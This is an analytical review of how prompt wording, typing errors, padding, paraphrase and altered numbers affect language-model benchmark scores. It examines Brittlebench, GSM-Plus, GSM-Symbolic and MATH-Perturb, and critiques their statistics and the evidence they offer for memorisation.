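One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. The first, the conventional method for multiple-choice questions, compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. The second let the model write an answer and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether it matched the gold answer.

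On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The improvement also held for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

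The multiple-choice experiment replaces probabilities with written answers and also replaces a fixed rule with a judge, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from more flexible matching. The MATH results are more informative because the conventional scorer was already applied to written answers and checked whether expressions were mathematically equivalent. Rankings were about as stable with that scorer as with the judge (0.96 for both), so a good matching rule can evidently keep rankings stable without a judge.

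Prompts affect correctness more than the conclusion of minimal impact suggests. Three people checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and correctness was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA. The remaining questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. A stable average can hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. Model rankings on GPQA also stayed unstable, with a correlation of 0.50 among the four open models when the judge scored the answers.

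The objection applies only partly to SCORE, which uses written answers instead of probabilities. Its scorer is still strict because it looks for a letter in a set closing sentence, and Nalbandyan and colleagues deliberately avoided more flexible extraction. Failed extraction could therefore explain some of the variation between prompts. It is a weaker explanation for the results on seeds and answer orders, where the requested format never changes, and for MATH, where the scorer recognises equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues tested neither reordered options nor random seeds, so their results don't contradict those parts of SCORE.

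More recent models still show both problems. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3, on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups. Gemma4-31B's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89%. On average, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly under the standard setup. The table shows how many they still answered correctly under every variation of one feature.

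| Feature varied | Setups | Right under all of them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | 6 | 60 |
| Prompt format | 4 | 40 |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31 |

Changing the scoring method lowered accuracy the most, which supports Hua and colleagues. But accuracy also fell by 15 points with reordering and 35 points with a change of format, even though both tests used written answers throughout. The loss from reordering is hard to attribute to the scorer, because the requested form of the answer stayed the same. The cause of the loss from changing the format is less clear, because Parupudi recorded only whether each answer counted as correct. Those records don't distinguish wrong choices from right ones written in a form the program couldn't read.

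## Separating sensitivity to wording from difficulty of the question

Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to measure how much of the variation in models' accuracy comes from a question's wording and how much from its difficulty. They apply a fixed list of edits to existing benchmarks and record whether each answer is right.

### Fifteen perturbations in four groups

| Group | Perturbations | Example |
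|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typing errors, missing common words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words, split words | "Which of these pla nets is clos est to the Sun?" |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | The clean question between two rows of quotation marks |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | "This matters a lot to me. Which of these planets is closest to the Sun?" |
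| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o | "Of these planets, which one lies nearest to the Sun?" |

The default settings give each word a 50% chance of a typing error. That is several times the rate at which people mistype, even on phones, so the typing results come from a stress test.

The source benchmarks include six multiple-choice sets: MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), MathQA (mathematics problems) and LogiQA (logical reading). The models are Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. Two of the open models were also tested on HumanEval, which requires written code, and GSM8K, which requires worked solutions.

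### Splitting the variance

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of wordings of question i, including the original, that the model answers correctly, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over all questions. Then

item variance = mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

wording variance = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Item variance is zero if the model has the same success rate on every question. Wording variance is zero if each question is either right in every wording or wrong in every wording. Expanding the two expressions and adding them gives

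(mean of pᵢ² − p̄²) + (p̄ − mean of pᵢ²) = p̄(1 − p̄)

The right-hand side is the variance of the whole set of ones and zeros, so the two parts account for all of it. The brittleness score is the wording part as a share of the total:

brittleness score = wording variance ÷ (item variance + wording variance)

Suppose a model answers four questions correctly in 100%, 100%, 50% and 0% of their wordings. The average is 0.625 and the item variance is 0.172. Only the third question contributes to the wording variance, which is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.0625. The total is 0.234, so the brittleness score is 27%.

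Romanou and colleagues score a model across several benchmarks by adding up the variance due to wording on each one and dividing by the sum of the total variances. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

### Why a high score can mislead

The brittleness score is a share of the total variation, so it can be high even when that variation is very small. A model that gets every question right in 95% of wordings has no item variance, so its brittleness score is 100%, although few users would call it fragile. The score should therefore always appear next to the accuracy drop.

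Guessing also raises the share of variance attributed to wording. If a model guesses on every question and its guesses change with every edit, its success rate will be about the same on all of them, and nearly all the variance will count as wording variance. This matters for GPQA, where wording accounted for over half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar competence on GPQA and MMLU, so that robustness is now the main difference between them. That may be true of MMLU, but guessing seems a likelier explanation for small open models on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

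### One run per wording

Randomness in the model's output inflates the wording share if the tester runs each wording only once. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording. If the tester runs each of 16 wordings once, the model will get about 13 right and 3 wrong. The formula attributes those differences to wording, even though every wording had the same chance of a correct answer. If the tester ran each wording many times, every wording would average about 80% and the apparent effect would disappear.

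A full decomposition therefore has a third part, the variance between repeated runs of the same text. Romanou and colleagues assume this part is negligible because they tried to make the models' output deterministic. Any remaining randomness is counted in the wording part, so they describe their wording share as an upper bound.

The third part can be large when models sample their answers. Brittlebench's method follows *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, the variation between repeated answers was typically larger. This makes the assumption worth testing, especially for GPT-5, though it doesn't show how much randomness remained in Brittlebench.

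In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran each setting eight times on 200 MMLU questions. Prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% under four prompts. This is compatible with Brittlebench's figure of over half for MMLU, which refers to the variance of individual answers, because many answers can change while the average barely moves. Messing's four prompts were also ordinary instructions without typing errors or padding.

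This result depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that produced many cut-off replies because it didn't ask for a letter. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that brittleness scores similarly depend on the list of perturbations, so readers can compare scores only between models tested on the same list.

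### The worst perturbation in each group

The table shows accuracy on clean items and, for each group of perturbations, the largest drop in percentage points that any single perturbation caused. The figures are averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Clean | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
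| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score. But the drops reported for each group are maximums, and the word-level group has six perturbations while the others have three, so it had more chances to produce a large drop. Averaged over all six edits, the word-level drop is 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5.

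The most damaging edit also differs between models, with Claude losing the most points from random runs of spaces and GPT-5 from typing errors. Typing errors alone lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, a wider gap than in the table. Neither comparison is precise. The 95% confidence intervals for the table's word-level drops run from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. The averages cover only six benchmarks, so one unusual benchmark can change them substantially.

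Paraphrasing lowered scores little, except for GPT-5, and raised the scores of two Llama models by about 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to understand than the original because it uses more standard language. If so, these results understate the effect of rewordings by people.

Splitting words, merging words, adding spaces around punctuation, adding a persona and adding an emotional phrase each lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 4.1 points. Such different edits are unlikely to be equally confusing. A difference in how the clean and altered items were run could produce this pattern, and repeating the clean run would be an easy way to check.

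### The rise from 12% to 21%

A revised version of Brittlebench reports drops of up to about 21%, up from 12% in the earlier version. The larger figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell 21.6 points, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when the question was put in quotation marks. With worked examples in the prompt, the same change lowered accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Both of the lower scores are below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably often failing to give an answer that the scorer could read.

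A change of scoring method may explain the difference between versions. Romanou and colleagues describe two ways to score open models: comparing option probabilities, and extracting a letter from a tag at the end of a written answer. The newer figures seem to come from written answers, since Qwen3-32B's clean accuracy rose from 54.8% to 81.5% between versions, while the figures for Claude and GPT-5 stayed the same. Hua and colleagues' answer-matching objection to consistency tests therefore applies here too. The 21% figure measures the combined effect of padding on the model's choice and on its ability to follow the required format.

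The results on GSM8K raise a similar doubt. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on clean items and gained 11.8 points from augmentation, while padding cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%. However, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test in which Llama 3.3 70B scored 92% on a sample of 100 GSM8K questions. Its lower score on the clean items is therefore probably due to something other than mathematical ability, and an edit that improved the model's formatting would look like one that improved its reasoning.

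### Changes in ranking

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any change, even two neighbouring models trading places. *perturber* describes the 63% as the rate at which two models swap, which is a much stronger claim, because six models form 15 pairs and a swap in any one of them changes the ranking.

Rank correlation measures how much the order of the models changed. It is 1 if the order stays the same and 0.94 if two neighbours among six models swap places. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typing errors, 0.67 for padding with quotation marks and 0.63 for padding with line breaks. Typing errors therefore changed the order about as much as three swaps of neighbours. Some of those swaps mean little, because Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B were less than two points apart to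 begin with.

### Two perturbations at once

Real messages often contain several flaws, so Romanou and colleagues also applied perturbations in pairs, testing Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit alone, and the second edit rarely undid the loss from the first. The order of the edits also mattered, because merging two words and then adding typing errors produces different text from doing the reverse.

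These results come from one small model that was already unusually sensitive to quotation marks. The meaning checks also covered only single edits. Two edits that each leave a question readable could together remove something needed to answer it, so the largest drops may include questions that people couldn't answer either.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but barely more robust. Romanou and colleagues tested it on inputs with typing errors, missing common words and runs of spaces. Without written reasoning, its accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21%, a drop of 2.79 points. With reasoning, it fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a drop of 2.38 points.

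The difference is statistically significant but small, and it disappears when the drop is measured relative to the number of errors the model made without perturbations. The perturbations increased that number by about a third in both conditions. GPT-5, acting as judge, also rated the reasoning slightly lower on perturbed questions, which suggests that perturbations often introduce errors before the reasoning can correct them.

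These drops are smaller than the average of 5.1 points that Claude lost under the same three edits in the main results. The reasoning test left out questions where the scorer couldn't extract an answer, which would hide any formatting failures. It may also have given more weight to large benchmarks such as MMLU.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on four benchmarks with errors in 10% of words, a much more realistic rate than Brittlebench's. The model did worse on the text with errors when reasoning was set to high than when it was off, although its accuracy on clean text was about 91% in both settings.

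| Error | Drop with reasoning off | Drop with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| Swapped letters | 5.0 | 8.7 |

They argue that a misread word early on can spread through a long chain of reasoning. The evidence is thin. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, and for neighbouring-key errors the pattern reversed on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, where reasoning halved the drop from 16 points to 8. Still, these results don't support the hope that more reasoning will make typing errors harmless.

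The same study tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 questions per benchmark, with three random seeds. On GSM8K, neighbouring-key errors lowered its accuracy from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapped letters lowered it to 56.9%. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" lowered it only to 84.0%, so adding text is not enough to cause the larger losses. This fits the theory that misspellings lower accuracy by breaking familiar words into unfamiliar tokens.

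### Does the question still mean the same thing?

AdvGLUE used panels of human readers to reject faulty items. Newer benchmarks mostly use a language model as judge, and their pass rates depend on what the judge has to decide.

| Check | What the judge decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Does the text keep the information needed for the gold answer? | Yes for 99.8% of four kinds of word-level edit |
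| *perturber* | Does the text have the same meaning? | Yes for 74% of word-level edits |

An edit can pass the first test and fail the second, as when a persona changes the tone of a question but not its answer. The first test is the right one for a benchmark that scores answers. The second is more useful for a general tool like *perturber*, whose users may apply it to text with no gold answer.

The two samples also differ. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 benchmark questions and found five failures, such as a split in "greater than" that broke the logic of a question. *perturber* used Llama 3.3 70B to judge 313 pairs made from only six short texts, some of which weren't questions. Its word-level group is also broader, including synonyms and confusable words such as "their" and "there".

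Neither judge is fully convincing. The one in *perturber* can detect some changes in meaning, since it accepted only 15% of edits that were meant to change the content. But it also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly be the same question.

GPT-5 may have been too lenient when it checked whether Brittlebench's edits had removed crucial information. Three human experts judged this too, and they agreed on 89% of their samples. In each of the other 11%, at least one expert thought crucial information was gone. GPT-5 flagged one sample in 480. If even half of the experts' objections were right, some of the word-level drop comes from questions that no longer have a clear answer.

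Romanou and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.962 between the embeddings of original and altered questions. This is weak evidence of validity, because a one-word edit that changes the answer, such as "closest" to "farthest", may barely change the embedding.

The criterion can be adapted to other tasks. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, had GPT-5.4 rate altered requests from 1 to 5 on how clear the correct tool call still was. Fifty requests with typing errors averaged 4.94, and none scored 2 or below.

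A stricter approach is to check every item before using it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) checked 4,473 altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems. Any edit meant to preserve the answer had to keep the original numbers. For paraphrases and misspelled versions, language models also ran two tests, one to confirm that the new text implied the original and another to confirm that the content and answer were intact.

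Filtering like this can make a benchmark easier, because heavily edited items are more likely to fail the checks. Golsefid accounts for this by grading each surviving item by how much its text changed, rather than by the level of damage requested from the generator. Auditing a sample, as in Brittlebench, takes less work but leaves the faulty items in the test.

### Answers that change while the average stays still

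Even with valid items, the accuracy drop can miss most of an edit's effect. *perturber* gives the example of swapping confusable words in 1,172 science questions from ARC. Each model changed about fifty answers, but the net change in accuracy was close to zero for every model. The average loss was 0.85 points, or about ten questions. If all fifty changes were between right and wrong, about thirty right answers became wrong and twenty wrong answers became right.

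In one case, a model was asked which option is not a form of precipitation, and its answer changed from wind to snow when "of" was changed to "off". In another, a few doubled spaces led a model to pick stained glass over a brick wall as the opaque object. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

Paraphrases have a similar effect. On a set of factual questions in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4o lost only 0.8 points of accuracy but had mismatched answers on 16.4% of questions. GPT-4.1 lost 2.6 points but had mismatched answers on only 9.1%. GPT-4o therefore looks more robust than GPT-4.1 when they are ranked by accuracy drop, but less robust when they are ranked by mismatches.

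The brittleness score detects some of these hidden changes, because changes from right to wrong or wrong to right add to the wording variance. Like the PromptSensiScore, it misses switches from one wrong answer to another, which a consistency rate would catch.

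## Task-specific tests of mathematical and logical reasoning

A tester can change the facts in an arithmetic problem and recompute the correct answer, because the answer follows from those facts by a fixed calculation. Testers can change logic questions in a similar way, because the rules of inference determine which conclusions follow from the premises. For most other text, somebody has to work out the new answer by hand.

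### One problem in seven versions

The table alters a problem from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Change | Problem | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean item) | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day? | $18 |
| New numbers | The ducks lay 20 eggs. She eats five, bakes with six and sells the rest for $3 each. | $27 |
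| Irrelevant sentence | "Two of the eggs are slightly smaller than average" follows the first sentence. | $18 |
| Reordered premises | The price comes first, then the eggs she uses, then the number laid. | $18 |
| Reversed question | She makes $18 a day. What does she charge for an egg? | $2 |
| Missing fact | The problem no longer gives the number of eggs laid. | None, and the model should point out the gap |
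| New method | She sells the first egg for $2 and each further egg for twice the price of the one before. | $1,022 |

In the clean item, Janet sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs at $2 each, for $18. The last version is a small edit, but the solver can no longer multiply nine by a single price and must add 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 512 instead.

Only adding the irrelevant sentence and reordering the premises preserve the problem's meaning. The other changes test whether the model changes its answer when it should. Together, three benchmarks cover most of these changes, but none isolates the effect of reordering.

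### Eight variations on every GSM8K question

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents eight variations of each of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, or 10,552 in all. Three variations change the numbers by replacing them with others that have the same number of digits, adding digits, or turning whole numbers into decimals and fractions. The other five add a step to the calculation, reverse the question, reword it, insert a useless sentence or remove a necessary fact.

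GPT-4 drafted the variations and their answers, and people corrected 18.85% of them. Some of the sentences GPT-4 added, which were meant to be irrelevant, had changed the answer. Li and colleagues report the performance drop rate and the share of pairs in which a model solves both the original problem and its variation. The newest models tested date from 2023, so the results don't describe current models.

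| Solver | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Drop rate (%) | Both right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.8 | 98.8 | −2.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 8.2 | 81.5 |
| MetaMath-70B | 82.1 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 52.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.6 | 61.2 | 16.9 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 56.7 | 40.0 | 29.4 | 32.3 |

People found the variations no harder than the originals, which is a useful control. But their last figure looks wrong, because someone who gets 96.8% of the originals and 98.8% of the variations right must get both right in at least 95.5% of pairs, unless the two scores come from different questions.

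The missing-fact questions have a large effect on the averages. Most open models lost nearly all their accuracy on them, inventing a solution instead of saying that a fact was missing. Because the overall drop rate is the mean of eight equal-sized groups, a total loss in one group adds 12.5 points to it, which is more than two fifths of Llama-2-70B's overall drop of 29.4%.

The questions in GSM-Plus that leave out a necessary fact may also explain why MetaMath-70B, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, beat GPT-3.5 on GSM8K but lost to it on GSM-Plus. GPT-3.5 got about 41% of a sample of these questions right. If MetaMath-70B got almost none right, it led GPT-3.5 by roughly 68% to 64% on the other seven variations. A model trained on problems that always have a solution will probably offer one even when a fact is missing, so failing these questions is weak evidence of how well it calculates.

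Swapping numbers, adding digits and rewording the question had little effect on most models, while using decimals and fractions hurt performance much more. This is evidence against the idea that models had simply memorised the answers to GSM8K, since any new number should then have hurt performance. Adding digits can mean just changing 16 to 1,600, which barely complicates the arithmetic.

### Problem templates and the memorisation inference

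*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses templates instead of having GPT-4 rewrite problems. A template is a problem with variables in place of its names and numbers, a range for each variable, and conditions that keep the problem sensible. For the egg problem, one condition would be that the ducks lay more eggs than Janet uses. A program then draws new values and calculates the answer.

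GSM-Symbolic turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generates 50 versions of each, giving 50 tests of 100 questions. Ten versions of each template were reviewed by hand, as was any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Other sets add one or two clauses to the problem, or insert a clause that looks relevant but isn't. The table shows accuracy for six of the 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

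| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Changing only the names left average accuracy close to the original score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) similarly cites many studies as showing that language models solve problems by complex pattern matching, without true mathematical understanding.

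The argument is that changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change the reasoning it needs, so a model that could reason would do equally well on the new version, and a model whose accuracy falls must have been relying on something it had memorised. This conclusion holds only if nothing else could have lowered the score. The extra-clause results can't support it, because those problems need more steps and are therefore harder.

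### Sampling error and larger numbers

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88% of the original questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average of 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that interval.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov compared all 25 models' results on the original and new questions. Individually, 21 models showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. When they compared seven largely unrelated models as a group, they found weak evidence of an overall decline (p = 0.047 for the largest model in each family, 0.078 for the smallest). Even this may overstate the evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be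 slightly easier than their variants, every model would seem to decline.

Two of the four significant differences may be errors in the published table. In the table, Gemma-7b falls from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama3-8b rises from 61.0% to 74.6%. In both cases, the second figure and its standard deviation are identical to those of the model's instruction-tuned version, so someone may have copied the wrong row.

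Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, so that it compares versions of the same problem. Eight models changed significantly, but Gemma-7b, whose 24-point fall was the largest in the original table, was not among them. Testing 20 models at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm, so at least some of these effects are probably real. The other 12 models may also have dropped, since there were still only 100 original questions, which may be too few to detect it.

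Larger numbers explain part of the remaining drop in accuracy. In the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the original problem has 62 toys but the template draws a total between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original question. Their checks were supposed to ensure that the original values met every condition. The ICLR Blogposts re-analysis estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points, though one template isn't enough to generalize to all hundred. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

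Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the numbers in the new questions are larger overall. When they controlled for this, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. The effect of large numbers also disappeared when the models wrote a program to do the calculation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic was a minor factor. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over four calculations, however, those rates give about a 96% and a 93% chance of making no mistake, which would account for 2 points of the model's 7.9-point drop and leave the rest unexplained.

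After eliminating other explanations for the drop in two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues were left only with patterns learned in training. But the drop also became insignificant when they reworded the worked solutions in the prompt, so sensitivity to the prompt's format remains a possible explanation.

### What the GSM-Symbolic results still support

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that most of the drops are significant under a different test of whether the 50 new scores differ from the original score. That test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. They concede that the results are not significant under the re-analysis's assumptions, and leave readers to choose between the two approaches.

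They also object to treating each answer as a matter of chance, because someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the people in it are called. When they changed the names but kept the numbers the same, Gemma2-9b sometimes failed on problems it had originally solved, so harder arithmetic can't explain the failures.

This is their best evidence from the ordinary templates, and it shows inconsistency more clearly than memorisation. A model that had memorised a question might well fail when the names change, but so might one whose reasoning works only most of the time. The experiment can't distinguish these two cases without a problem the model is known never to have seen.

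The 50 tests also show that a single GSM8K score is unreliable. Gemma2-9b's best and worst results were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Chance alone would produce gaps this large, though Mirzadeh and colleagues find them striking. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, while 100 independent questions, each with a 79% chance of success, would give 4.1. The variance of a score also naturally grows as accuracy falls from near 100% towards 50%, so the wider spread on harder problems does not confirm their suggestion that pattern matching is breaking down.

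### Clauses that should make no difference

The drops on GSM-NoOp, the irrelevant-clause set, are far too large to be sampling error, and the re-analysis found a significant decline for all 25 models. The reported drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini, which fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp, a performance drop rate of about 78%.

In the best-known example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five. This is a mistake because smaller kiwis still count toward the total, but other items are less clear. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation does not affect the gold answer, but conditions that begin with "if" matter in most school problems, so a pupil could reasonably ask why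 this one was there.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on newer models. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released GSM-NoOp, so the rerun used a replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause intended to be irrelevant for each of 945 usable questions, and GPT-5.5 judged whether a reasonable solver might take it into account. Only 117 clauses passed as irrelevant.

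With all the clauses included, the drop was almost the same as in the original paper. On the 117 approved questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. These results do not show that Opus 4.6 is misled by every irrelevant fact, though the 2024 models may have been.

The filter may have made the test too easy, though, because GPT-5.5 is itself a language model and may have rejected the clauses most likely to mislead language models. For example, it rejected a clause saying that an item had cost €12 "last month", a detail most careful readers would ignore. A second automatic judge kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed only modestly. The losses were still indistinguishable from zero under the more lenient judge, which makes the result more convincing.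 A panel of human readers, like AdvGLUE's, would be a better check.

Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the older results either. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight worked examples whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. The examples should have made it clear that such clauses were to be ignored, yet Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Another of their experiments counts against simple pattern matching. They put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause. A pattern-matching model could have answered correctly by copying those steps, but several models barely improved.

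### Small edits that require a different method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests models on altered versions of 279 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset. Twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each problem, making as few edits as possible. The simple version has a new answer but can be solved by the same method as the original. The hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, more difficult method. Models weren't allowed to use tools, because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

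The reasoning models of the time scored about as well on the simple versions as on the originals. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 92.5%, 91.0% and 78.1%. GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. The 16.49-point drop for o1-mini in the abstract is measured from the simple versions; the drop from the originals is 15.8 points.

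These drops reflect added difficulty as well as a lack of robustness, because the annotators designed the hard versions to be more difficult. A mathematician who had never seen the original problems would probably score lower on the hard versions too. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each model and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation.

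In one problem, three people are picked at random from a round table of ten, and the chance that they were sitting together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order and each must sit next to the previous speaker, so the second speaker has to be in the middle. This lowers the chance to 1/36, but Claude still answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts, it was right ten times, and only three of its ten mistakes were of this kind. It evidently could solve the hard version, but sometimes answered the easier one instead.

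Literal recall seems to be rare. For most models, fewer than 10% of the errors on altered problems matched the original problem's answer, and the researchers found only one case of a model repeating its old response. They suggest instead that models memorise techniques and apply them without checking whether they fit. As evidence, they report that models shown the original problem and its solution then failed some hard versions they had previously solved, but did better on others. Some of those changes would have happened anyway if the models' answers varied as much between attempts as Claude's did on the round-table problem.

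MATH-Perturb also allows a more direct test of memorisation, because 164 of its problems come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. If a model has memorised the training problems, changing the numbers should lower its accuracy on them but not on the test problems.

| Model | Training problems: original | Training problems: simple version | Test problems: original | Test problems: simple version |
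|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.7 | 87.8 | 92.2 | 95.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

MetaMath-13B, fine-tuned on data derived from MATH and GSM8K, lost 25 points on altered training problems but gained slightly on altered test problems. Harder arithmetic or ambiguous wording would have affected both groups, so neither explains the difference. Llama-3.1-8B has a milder version of the same pattern.

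The evidence of memorisation is thin for the strongest models. Claude's accuracy fell slightly more on the test problems than on the training problems, and o1-mini's hardly changed on either. Gemini's results are consistent with memorisation, but its 4.9-point loss on the training problems amounts to eight answers. The comparison also cannot detect memorisation of the test problems, which have been public since 2021. Still, it is a much better basis for inferring memorisation than a drop in the overall average.

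### Logic questions with altered options

ReClor-plus and LogiQA-plus modify existing multiple-choice logic questions by shuffling the options and by replacing the correct option with a statement that none of the others is correct. For example, suppose a question says that every telescope in a shop is new and some of them are imported. The correct option is "Some new telescopes are imported", and the wrong options include "All new telescopes are imported". After the replacement, a solver has to reject all the other options instead of just recognising the right conclusion.

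Shuffling raises the same issue as reordering the options in general benchmarks, since a preference for one letter can look like a failure of logic. The replacement is more specific to reasoning, but if the new statement is the right answer to every question in a set, a model that always picks it will get full marks. Fine-tuning a model on such questions, or putting several of them in the prompt, may teach it to do that. A fair version would include questions where the statement appears but is wrong.

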